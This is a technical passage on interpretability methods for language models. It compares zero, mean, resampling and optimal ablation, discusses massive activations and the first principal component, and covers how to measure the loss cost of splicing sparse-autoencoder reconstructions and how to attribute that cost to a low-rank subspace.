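Resampling often does more damage than mean ablation, even though resampled values are more realistic, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the toy model, a plural text with a singular donor has a loss of 6.00, compared with 2.13 for the position mean. A singular text with a singular donor has a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.13 for the position mean, but this improvement is far too small to compensate. Li and Janson give the extreme case of a model that is always certain and always right. Without the component, it should divide its probability evenly between the two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With the component from the other input, it puts all its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

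This holds more generally if the logits depend linearly on a. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over donors is at least the loss at the donors' mean. Resampling also makes a larger edit than mean ablation. When the donor is independent of the input, the expected squared length of the change is twice as large (32 versus 16 in the toy model).

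Real later layers are not linear, so the order can reverse. If a coordinate is always 10 or −10 and the later layers malfunction near 0, the mean is the worse choice. A gap between the two results is therefore informative in either direction, but neither result measures only the effect of deletion.

### The constant that minimises the loss

Optimal ablation removes as much of the insertion effect as one constant can. It chooses

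a* = argmin over a of E[loss with x′ = x − P(x − a)],

where the average E runs over the texts of interest. The result answers the question of how well the rest of the model could do without any information from the subspace. In the toy model, the best constant is 6, which gives even odds.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than inserting the best constant. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random for each text. In the toy model, always inserting 12 gives a loss of 3.00 and always inserting 4 gives 1.13, so resampling has an expected loss of 2.06, their average. The best single constant must do at least as well as any such average. It must also do at least as well as zero and the means, which are constants too. If each position has its own constant, the best choice is also at least as good as the position mean.

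The mean would be the optimal constant if the output were linear in a and the loss were squared error. Neither condition holds, because the model has nonlinear layers and the loss is cross-entropy, so Li and Janson train the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a residual-stream subspace, only the r numbers Uᵀa need training (or r per position), and the model's weights stay fixed.

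Optimal ablation was tested on 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the other name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. If these ratios carried over to residual-stream subspaces, most of the damage from an ordinary ablation would come from the values it inserts. They may not carry over, because a single head contributes far less to x than a dominant direction does, and the prompts follow a narrow template.

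As a check, Li and Janson compared the rankings from four ablation methods with those from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with its value on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resampling ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

A low loss under optimal ablation is also ambiguous. Li and Janson concede that the constant may activate a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task, and that some insertion effect may remain, because if every possible value strongly indicates some particular input, no constant is neutral. The interpretation also depends on the choice of loss. Li and Janson compare the edited model's predictions with those of the intact model, so the damage can't be negative. If the experimenter uses the actual next tokens instead, the trained constant can also improve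 predictions on that kind of text for reasons unrelated to the subspace, much like a small amount of fine-tuning. (In the toy model, the choice of loss moves the optimum from 6 to about 6.2.) With either loss, the damage must be measured on text that wasn't used to train a*.

### Massive activations set to zero and to their mean

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a very clear contrast between zero and mean ablation. The paper counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short text's hidden state are massive. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141,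 while the median activation was about 0.2.

Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these few numbers once, at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Model and edit | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
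| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations had no effect, so editing activations does not by itself explain the result. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, which the model needs to be present but whose values it does not use as information about the text. They connect this to attention, since later tokens attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations. Variance can also be large without being important, since the standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation and removing that variation made no measurable difference.

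The "mean" in this experiment is the average of the massive values alone, and it replaces only those values. If two tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens have a value of about 2,557 and the rest are near zero, the global mean of the coordinate is about 1.2, so replacing the massive values with the global mean would be almost the same as setting them to zero. Two experiments that both report "mean ablation" can therefore get completely different results for the same coordinate.

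### Replacing the first principal component

Delisle and Tan applied the same contrast to PC1 at the middle layer of eight models. They replaced its coefficient with the global mean or the mean at the same position, leaving everything else in x unchanged. For comparison, they removed the second principal component (PC2) and, separately, each of five random directions. The table gives cross-entropy in nats on WikiText articles.

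| Model | Unedited | PC1 at position mean | PC1 at global mean | Random direction removed | PC2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.599 | 2.747 |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 3.933 | 4.728 | 3.938 | 4.219 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.007 | 3.188 | 3.005 | 2.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 2.761 | 3.089 | 2.759 | 2.665 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.054 | 4.198 | 3.986 | 3.997 |
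| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.292 | 3.694 | 3.162 | 3.174 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.271 | 3.379 | 2.969 | 3.046 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 4.437 | 8.443 | 2.585 | 2.575 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component along PC1, one direction out of 4,096, with its global mean raises the loss by 2.01 nats. Replacing it with its position mean instead gives an increase of zero to three decimal places. Switching from the global mean to the position mean also eliminates more than 98% of the loss increase in GPT-2 and both Gemma models. So in these four models, nearly all of PC1's apparent importance at this layer comes from a signal that depends on the position and hardly at all on the text.

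The location of the large values explains most of this. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, and similarly in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, every text also begins with the same beginning-of-sequence token. That token can't attend to later ones, so its activation is identical in every text, and replacing it with the position mean leaves it unchanged. Replacing activations with the global mean almost erases the first token's large value and adds a small share of it to every other token.

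The position mean helps much less in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the loss still rises by 1.86 nats, and in Pythia-6.9B, where about three quarters of the damage remains. The remaining damage could come from losing information about the text that PC1 carries, from false values introduced by the position mean, or from both. In Qwen, PC1 dominates the variance even without the first token, so large values must occur at other positions, and probably not at the same ones in every text. If one text in 50 has a value of 5,000 at some position and the others have zero, the position mean is 100, which is far too small for the one text and too large for the other 49.

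Li and Janson suggest an extension that could separate these cases. The experimenter trains k constants instead of one and uses whichever gives the lowest loss for each input. If two constants, one for massive tokens and one for ordinary tokens, brought Qwen's loss back to about 2.58, the useful content of PC1 would be little more than which tokens are massive. This is no longer a total ablation, since the choice of constant depends on the input. It tests how much information about the coefficient the model needs, rather than whether it needs any.

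Removing random directions hardly affects the loss, but these directions hold very little variance, so this comparison shows only that removing an arbitrary direction is harmless. PC2 is a stricter comparison. In GPT-2, removing PC2 raises the loss by 0.29 nats, about 70 times as much as replacing PC1 with its position mean. This doesn't show that PC2 carries more information about the text, because PC2 may have a positional component of its own and the table has no position-mean result for it. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 lowers the loss by 0.09 nats. This is possible because an intact model is not necessarily at its best on a particular corpus, and removing a component can happen to correct a bias.

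### Removing the signal before it reaches the layer

These results measure only how much the layers after the edit still depend on the signal. Delisle and Tan also removed the signal earlier, by setting the PC1 component of an MLP's output to zero. They tested the two earlier MLPs in each model that wrote most strongly along this direction. In a second version, they restored the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer to see whether that would undo the damage. The table shows the MLP with the larger effect in each of the five models where the loss rose clearly.

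| Model | MLP edited | Unedited | PC1 removed from MLP output | PC1 put back at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 3 | 3.975 | 4.746 | 4.520 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Layer 3 | 3.149 | 3.806 | 3.808 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Layer 4 | 2.969 | 3.209 | 3.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1 | 2.600 | 10.910 | 10.819 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Layer 3 | 2.579 | 10.111 | 10.381 |

Removing a random direction orthogonal to PC1 from the same outputs changed the loss by at most 0.001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early edit raised the loss by 8.3 nats, about four times as much as replacing PC1 with its global mean at layer 16, and putting the coefficient back at layer 16 reversed only 1% of that increase. This is probably because the layers in between already depend on the signal, so by layer 16 its absence has altered the rest of the activation, which the restored coefficient can't repair. In Pythia-6.9B,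 putting the coefficient back reversed about three quarters of the increase, so the later layers account for more of the effect in that model.

In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the early edits changed the loss by at most 0.016 nats. The signal could still be important in the early layers, because other components may write it too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations appear within a single layer in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B but build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. Removing one MLP's contribution would be a weak test in models like Phi-2 and OPT.

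### Whether a constant signal counts

A constant signal counts fully when the question is whether the model can run without the component. Dropping PC1 to compress activations or save computation will break Llama-3.1-8B, even if PC1 reveals little about the text. Position-mean ablation is the relevant test for finding what the model has computed about a text that a dictionary has failed to represent, and it shows no effect in Llama.

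A dictionary still has to reproduce the signal in both cases. Its offset b can store one constant for all tokens but not a value of 1,000 that appears only at the first token, so the dictionary must use latents to represent that value. The damage measured by global-mean ablation is therefore relevant to how much a faulty reconstruction harms the model, but it should not be described as missing information.

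### Which replacement to use by default

Researchers disagree about the best default, partly because they have different experiments in mind. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend taking activations from a matched prompt, such as one about the Colosseum in place of one about the Eiffel Tower, rather than adding Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. On prompts with two names in GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Exchanging the names produced the same pattern with the roles reversed. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and they raise the same concern about ablations in general.

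Matched prompts work well for a narrow task, but ordinary web text has no natural counterpart that differs in only one respect. A matched donor prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement still carries information about the input and the ablation is only partial.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, replaces a component's value with its value from another input, rather than with zero or the mean. If an explanation is right that the value doesn't matter for some behaviour, this replacement should leave the behaviour intact. Passing this strict test is strong evidence for the claim. Failing it is less informative about how much information the component carried, because a wrong value can disrupt the model more than the loss of that information would.

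Li and Janson regard optimal ablation as the right measure of importance, because any additional loss under another total ablation comes from the inserted value. Their argument is convincing for the question they ask, which is the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. However, optimal ablation requires training for each subspace and rank, and for a random-subspace control.

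The position mean is a sensible first replacement to try when ablating a low-rank component of the residual stream. It needs no training, and the optimal position-specific constant can't do worse on the same text. If the position mean barely raises the loss, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the optimal constant won't raise it much either. If the position mean does raise the loss, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, the experimenter still has to find out how much of the increase a better constant would remove. Joint resampling shows how much a realistic but wrong value raises the loss. The global mean is worth reporting alongside these results as a separate measure of how much the model depends on the constant signal.

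## Splicing in the reconstruction and restoring the missing part

Restoration experiments start from a model that runs on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ instead of x. Making that substitution, called splicing, takes two passes over the same held-out text:

1. Run the intact model and record the loss and the predicted distribution p at each position.
2. Run the model again up to the dictionary's layer, replace x with x̂ at every position, let the remaining layers run, and record the loss and the new distribution q.

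The splice cost is the average rise in loss, L(x̂) − L(x). *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which don't overlap with the dictionary's training data, and leaves padding tokens out of the average.

Preprocessing can let information bypass the dictionary. OpenAI's dictionaries, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), take centred and rescaled activations as input. To splice the reconstruction back in, the experimenter has to undo both steps using the token's original mean and length. The later layers then receive these two numbers exactly, however poor the dictionary is. In a model with massive activations, the length alone is enough to identify the tokens that carry them.

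Gao and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as well as the change in cross-entropy. It compares the full predicted distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)], summed over all tokens t in the vocabulary.

Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and splicing swaps the last two. If the first token comes next, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.04 nats. On text sampled from the intact model, the increase in loss equals the KL divergence on average, because averaging ln p(t) − ln q(t) over tokens drawn from p gives the KL formula, where p and q are the intact and spliced models' distributions.

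Splicing can lower the loss on some text. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found this at one attention layer of Gemma-7B, where replacing the activation with its mean also lowered the loss. They attribute this to a mismatch between their text and the model's training data. KL divergence can't be negative, so it would still register the change. This makes it the better measure of how far the spliced model departs from the original, although cross-entropy is better for measuring harm to prediction.

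### Loss recovered and its baseline

Many papers don't report the splice cost directly. They report a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_splice) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

Here L_clean is L(x), L_splice is L(x̂), and L_ablated is the loss after replacing the whole activation with an uninformative value, usually zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

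The score depends heavily on L_ablated. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3 and the zero-ablated model 13. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, even though splicing adds 1 nat of loss, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7. If we use mean ablation instead of zero ablation and the ablated loss is 7, the score falls to (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 80%, for the same dictionary and the same spliced model.

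Even mean ablation is an easy baseline to beat. When every position holds the same vector, the later layers receive no information about the text, so the best they can do is predict tokens by their overall frequency. Zero ablation can give a higher loss, such as 13 nats, which is worse than the 12.5 nats from guessing uniformly among 256,000 tokens.

Critics in online forums have argued that a score above 90% is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality. For example, Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.97 nats for Pythia-6.9B and 4.54 nats for Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth of its size. If the ablated loss is 10.8 nats, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, replacing the large model entirely with the small one would score 80%.

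The zero baseline remains common, and both *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* use it. Conmy, a co-author of the gated autoencoder paper, said in a LessWrong comment that they kept it mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. A mean baseline also requires stating where the mean was calculated. The updated paper lists the cross-entropy losses, so readers can rescale the scores themselves.

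Other scores with similar names don't use ablation. The 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports 2 − L_splice/L_clean, which is zero when splicing doubles the loss. The dictionary in the example would score 50% on this scale.

Loss recovered also hides the differences that matter for a low-rank component. In an experiment described below, Delisle and Tan reduced the loss added by splicing in Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. With an ablated loss of 12 nats, this 44% reduction would raise the score only from 98.8% to 99.3%. Reporting raw losses in nats avoids this problem and lets readers compute the other scores.

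### Compute-equivalent loss

A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge in isolation, so Gao and colleagues propose converting it into training compute. Their measure is the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the spliced one, as a fraction of the original model's training compute. When they spliced a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered with the zero baseline.

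We can do this calculation roughly with Delisle and Tan's losses. Splicing raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, slightly above the intact Pythia-1.4B's 3.190. The Pythia models trained on about the same amount of text, so compute is roughly proportional to model size, and the spliced model performs like one trained with about a fifth of the compute. The dictionaries were small and trained on only five million tokens, so a drop in performance this large is unsurprising. With a baseline of 10.8 nats, loss recovered would still be 97%.

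Converting nats to compute matters because the same drop in loss takes more compute in a better model. Going from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, a little over twice the size, lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, while going from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, about five times the size, lowers it by only 0.22.

However, this measure requires losses for a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Conmy considers it a useful but resource-intensive supplement to loss recovered, not a replacement. The measure is most valuable for judging whether a dictionary is good enough overall. Comparing two edits at the same layer of the same model requires only their losses in nats.

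### Restoration curves

Restoration divides the loss increase caused by splicing according to whether the error lies inside or outside the subspace. The increase that remains is L(x̂ + Pe) − L(x) after restoring the error inside the subspace, and L(x̂ + (I − P)e) − L(x) after restoring the error outside it.

Repeating this at increasing rank gives two curves. At r = 0, the first equals the full increase in loss from splicing, and the second is zero. At r = d, the two values swap. The invented figures below are for a dictionary whose reconstruction raises the loss by 0.100 nats when spliced into a 2,304-dimensional residual stream.

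| Rank r | Cost left after restoring inside | Cost left after restoring outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 2,304 | 0 | 0.100 |

Restoring four directions removes half of the harm, and restoring the next twelve removes little more. The rest must be spread over many directions. At rank 4, errors inside the subspace and errors outside it cause separate harms that add up to 0.085, less than the 0.100 the errors cause together. This interaction makes it harder to convert the harm into shares, which the next section covers.

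A steep first curve may simply mean that the subspace contains a lot of error. Random subspaces of equal rank are a weak control for this, since four random directions out of 2,304 hold only about 0.2% of the squared error. A stricter control adds back a fraction s of the whole error, giving x̂ + se. If the subspace holds a share q of the squared error, setting s = 1 − √(1 − q) leaves the same mean squared error as restoring the subspace. For q = 20%, s is about 0.11. If 0.080 nats of degradation remained under this control and 0.050 remained after restoring the four directions, the error in those directions would be more harmful than expected from its size.

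Measuring small differences between such runs takes a lot of text. For a Pythia-410M dictionary with eight active latents, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* estimates that splicing raised the loss by 76%, but even with 200 sequences of 256 tokens, the 95% interval runs from 62% to 95%. Comparing x̂ and x̂ + Pe on the same documents and resampling the differences by document should give a narrower interval, because documents with high loss under one version usually have high loss under the other.

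The result also depends on how long the dictionary was trained. In the same research log, increasing the training data for a Pythia-70M dictionary from 10 to 50 million tokens cut the rise in loss from 66% to 33%. A restoration curve for the 10-million-token dictionary could therefore point to directions that a better-trained dictionary would learn.

### Linear and nonlinear error in Gemma-2-9B

Engels and colleagues ran the earlier restoration experiment, with the linear error Mx and the nonlinear error e − Mx, on all the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B that had about 60 active latents or a width of about 16,000. They expressed the recovery as a percentage of the increase in loss caused by splicing, so the result doesn't depend on an ablation baseline.

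They compared the loss each added part recovered with two measures of its size: its average length relative to that of x̂, and the share of the missing variance it restored. From this they concluded that each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The linear error is not a low-rank component, since M is an unrestricted matrix. Engels and colleagues mention low-rank dense side channels only as a possible direction for dictionary design. Some of the linear error only corrects the length of the reconstruction. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than x, and the linear error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so roughly a quarter of the error's squared length lay along x. A restoration curve over the leading eigenvectors of the covariance of Mx would show whether a few directions account for most of the recovery.

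### Carrying the first principal component outside the dictionary

Restoring the error in a subspace is the same as giving the later layers the true activation there:

x̂ + Pe = x̂ + P(x − x̂) = Px + (I − P)x̂.

Restoration carries Px past an existing dictionary. Delisle and Tan's bypass does the same for PC1, but they trained a new dictionary on activations with PC1 removed. The table shows how much splicing in reconstructions from their standard and bypass dictionaries worsens the model's predictions, in nats, along with the change in reconstruction error outside PC1.

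| Model | PC1's share of variance | Standard splice cost | Bypass splice cost | Reduction in cost | Reduction in error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% | 1.9% |
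| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The bypass reduced the loss added by splicing in all nine models, but by a large amount only in Qwen. Even there, the reduction of 0.05 nats was tiny compared with the 5.9 nats added by replacing PC1 with its global mean. Qwen depends heavily on PC1, but the standard dictionary already preserved most of what Qwen uses from it.

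The splicing measurements use one training seed per model and 256 text sequences, or about 18,000 predictions, which is thin evidence for the smallest differences, such as 0.001 nats in Pythia-70M. The bypass also has slightly more to work with, because it uses the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 active latents. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active latents to 63, the bypass kept 99% of its advantage in reconstruction error in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. This control didn't measure the effect of splicing on predictions.

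Most of Qwen's improvement probably comes from latents that no longer have to represent PC1. In the standard dictionary, about 27 of the 64 active latents had some alignment with PC1 even on ordinary tokens, compared with about 3 in GPT-2. Removing PC1 from the input reduced the squared error outside PC1 by 15% on ordinary tokens. The reduction was 88% on the 2% of tokens with the largest norms, where nearly all active latents had been aligned with PC1.

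In seven of the nine models, the harm from splicing in the reconstruction fell by a larger percentage than the error outside PC1. One possible reason is that this error fell most at the large-norm tokens, by 57% in GPT-2 compared with 2% at other tokens. Later tokens attend heavily to large-norm tokens, so errors there could affect many predictions. Another possible reason is that the small error along PC1 was also harmful. Running the standard dictionary with only its PC1 error corrected would help distinguish these explanations.

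### Restoring a component and retraining without it

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a dictionary can use two latents per token, each covering one coordinate, and x = (10, 3, 2). It uses them for the two largest coordinates and returns x̂ = (10, 3, 0), so e = (0, 0, 2). Restoring the error in the first coordinate changes nothing because that error is zero. But if a side channel carries the first coordinate and the dictionary is retrained, its two latents can cover the other two coordinates, and the reconstruction becomes exact.

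Although the dictionary reproduced the first coordinate perfectly, that coordinate was therefore crowding out other information. Restoration identifies which of a given dictionary's errors are harmful, whereas retraining shows how well a different dictionary could do if it didn't have to represent the component.

If x̂_B is the reconstruction from the bypass, including the component it carries separately, the total gain splits into two parts:

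L(x̂) − L(x̂_B) = [L(x̂) − L(x̂ + Pe)] + [L(x̂ + Pe) − L(x̂_B)].

The first bracket is the gain from restoration, and the second is the further gain from retraining. Delisle and Tan's comparison gives only the total. Since error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the standard dictionaries' total error, the second bracket is probably larger in Qwen, but only a run with Pe restored can confirm this. The split also does not fully separate the two gains, because the bypass dictionary can still write along PC1 and disturb the value that the side channel carries.

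Retraining also introduces random variation, so splicing in reconstructions from two dictionaries trained with different seeds will raise the language model's loss by somewhat different amounts, even if neither dictionary has a bypass. A fair test would train several seeds with and without the bypass, plus dictionaries that bypass a random direction. Restoration avoids this variation because the dictionary stays fixed. Fine-tuning the language model to work with x̂ is a different intervention, which a later section discusses alongside unnatural activations.

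### Carrying information forward from earlier layers

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) also trained dictionaries on what remained after removing a predictable part of the activation. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from each of several chosen layers to the next, then trained each later layer's dictionary on what the map failed to predict. To reconstruct a later layer, they applied the map to the reconstruction of the earlier one and added the later layer's dictionary output.

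One experiment replaced the activations at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B with dictionary reconstructions. Ordinary dictionaries explained 82% to 90% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, and ReSAEs explained 78% to 86%. But when every dictionary took its input from the intact model, ReSAEs gave lower cross-entropy at every setting. With 320 active latents per layer, their cross-entropy was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

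In the more demanding test, each dictionary receives activations that the earlier replacements have already altered. In Pythia, ordinary dictionaries did better than ReSAEs when few latents were active, but ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents. In Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats and ordinary dictionaries raised it by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the spacing between layers.

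Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs devote more of their capacity to information that the model uses. ReSAEs may also benefit from a larger budget of active latents. When every dictionary reads intact activations, the replacement at layer 18 overwrites the effects of the earlier replacements, so the loss depends only on the reconstruction at that layer. An ordinary dictionary builds that reconstruction from k active latents, but a ReSAE also uses the active latents from the three earlier layers, for up to 4k in total.

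The result is further evidence that explained variance can rank dictionaries in the wrong order. However, the result does not measure the importance of a low-rank component, because the affine maps are full matrices and remove whatever an earlier layer can predict, however many directions it occupies. Poduval and colleagues suggest low-rank maps to save memory. Varying the rank of these maps would show how much of the improvement a few directions provide.

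## Turning changes in loss into a share due to the low-rank component

Restoration experiments often end in a claim such as "these four directions account for 40% of the loss increase from splicing". The increase is L(x̂) − L(x), and the 40% is the share due to Pe, the dictionary's error inside the subspace. Four losses are enough to estimate this share, but they give two different estimates. The figures below are invented.

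| What the later layers receive | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| x, the intact activation | 3.00 |
| x̂, the reconstruction | 3.20 |
| x̂ + Pe, with the error inside the subspace restored | 3.12 |
| x̂ + (I − P)e, with the error outside it restored | 3.05 |

The restore-first share starts from the spliced model and corrects the subspace before anything else:

(L(x̂) − L(x̂ + Pe)) / (L(x̂) − L(x)) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%.

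The restore-last share corrects everything outside the subspace first, and counts only what the subspace adds at the end:

(L(x̂ + (I − P)e) − L(x)) / (L(x̂) − L(x)) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%.

### The interaction between the two parts

The shares differ because the two errors do more harm together than they do separately. The error inside the subspace costs 0.05 nats if everything else is correct. The error outside it costs 0.12 (3.12 − 3.00). Together they cost 0.20, so 0.03 nats appear only when both are present. This remainder is the interaction:

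interaction = splice cost − cost of Pe alone − cost of (I − P)e alone.

Restoring the subspace first gives a higher share because it removes the interaction as well as the subspace's own 0.05. Restoring it last removes only the 0.05. Across both parts, restore-first shares add up to 40% + 75% = 115%, and restore-last shares add up to 25% + 60% = 85%.

It may seem odd that two errors at right angles can interact at all. For a small error u, the loss is approximately

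L(x − u) ≈ L(x) − gᵀu + ½uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. Substituting u = Pe + (I − P)e gives one set of terms for each part plus a cross term, (Pe)ᵀH(I − P)e, which is the interaction. The cross term vanishes if H doesn't mix the subspace with the rest, but right angles alone don't guarantee that.

For example, suppose the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates, and the loss is the squared error in that sum. An error of (1, 1) gives a loss of 4, while the error in either coordinate alone gives a loss of 1, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. An error of (1, −1) gives no loss because the two errors cancel. The interaction is then −2, and restoring either coordinate alone raises the loss from 0 to 1. Large errors can also have a negative interaction without cancelling, because once one error has badly damaged the model's predictions,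 a second adds little to the loss.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the parts that jointly produce it, averages each part's contribution over every order of restoring the parts. With two parts there are only two orders, so the subspace's Shapley share is the average of 40% and 25%, or 32.5%. The rest gets 67.5%, and the shares now add up to 100%. Each part's share equals its own effect on the loss plus half of the interaction, divided by the total, which for the subspace is (0.05 + 0.015) / 0.20 = 32.5%.

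The equal split is a convention that no experiment could prove right or wrong. Someone deciding whether to carry the subspace past an existing dictionary needs the restore-first share, because it gives the reduction in loss they would get. The restore-last share is better for judging whether error in the subspace would do harm in an otherwise intact activation. The Shapley share is useful when the shares in a table must sum to the total. It also extends to more parts, though n parts require 2ⁿ losses (eight for three parts, 1,024 for ten). Dividing the rest of the error into smaller groups can change the subspace's Shapley share, but only through interactions among three or more groups, which the second-order approximation doesn't contain.

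Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear error back separately, so their published percentages are restore-first shares. Because the two parts make up the whole error, the restore-last shares can be calculated from the same runs. The restore-last share of the linear error is 100% minus the restore-first share of the nonlinear error, and vice versa. If the two published percentages for a dictionary add up to more than 100%, the excess is the interaction as a fraction of the loss increase caused by splicing in the dictionary's reconstruction.

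### How large interactions get in practice

Removal experiments have the same structure, and their interactions can be large. Delisle and Tan identified the 50 latents in their Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary that did the most damage when zeroed individually, then removed all 50 contributions from the reconstruction at once. This raised the loss by 5.652 nats. Removing only the part of those contributions along PC1 raised it by 4.433 nats, and removing only the part outside PC1 raised it by 1.982. The two separate increases add up to 6.415, so the interaction is −0.763. PC1's share of the damage is 78% if we remove its part alone and 65% if we count what its removal adds after the rest is gone. The Shapley share is 72%.

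Delisle and Tan repeated the three removals on a different group, all latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was more than five times the median. The table shows five of their nine models, with interactions and shares calculated from their losses.

| Model | Latents removed | Whole contribution | PC1 part only | Rest only | Interaction | PC1 share, removed alone | PC1 share, removed after the rest |
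|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.977 | 0.185 | 0.780 | +0.012 | 19% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 2.626 | 2.148 | 0.558 | −0.080 | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 2.385 | 0.825 | 1.318 | +0.242 | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 7.719 | 6.114 | 0.662 | +0.943 | 79% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 1.071 | 0.128 | 1.240 | −0.297 | 12% | −16% |

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the order hardly matters, so a single percentage would be enough. In Pythia-70M, removing only the part outside PC1 raises the loss more than removing everything, so PC1's share is negative in one order and positive in the other. The Shapley share would be about −2%, which hides this difference in sign. The sign of Qwen's interaction depends on which latents are included, since it is positive for this group of 141 but negative for the top 50.

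Adding up separate experiments can be much more misleading than choosing the wrong order. When Delisle and Tan removed the top 50 Qwen latents one at a time and summed the increases in loss, the total was 5.504 nats, close to the figure for removing them together. But the PC1 parts accounted for 0.276 nats, or 5% of that total, compared with 65% to 78% when the latents were removed together. Removing one latent's PC1 part probably changes the large PC1 coefficient very little, while the rest of its contribution no longer cancels against the other latents. Delisle and Tan warn that the one-at-a-time ratio is not a causal decomposition of the loss. Measuring a subspace's share requires editing the whole subspace in one run.

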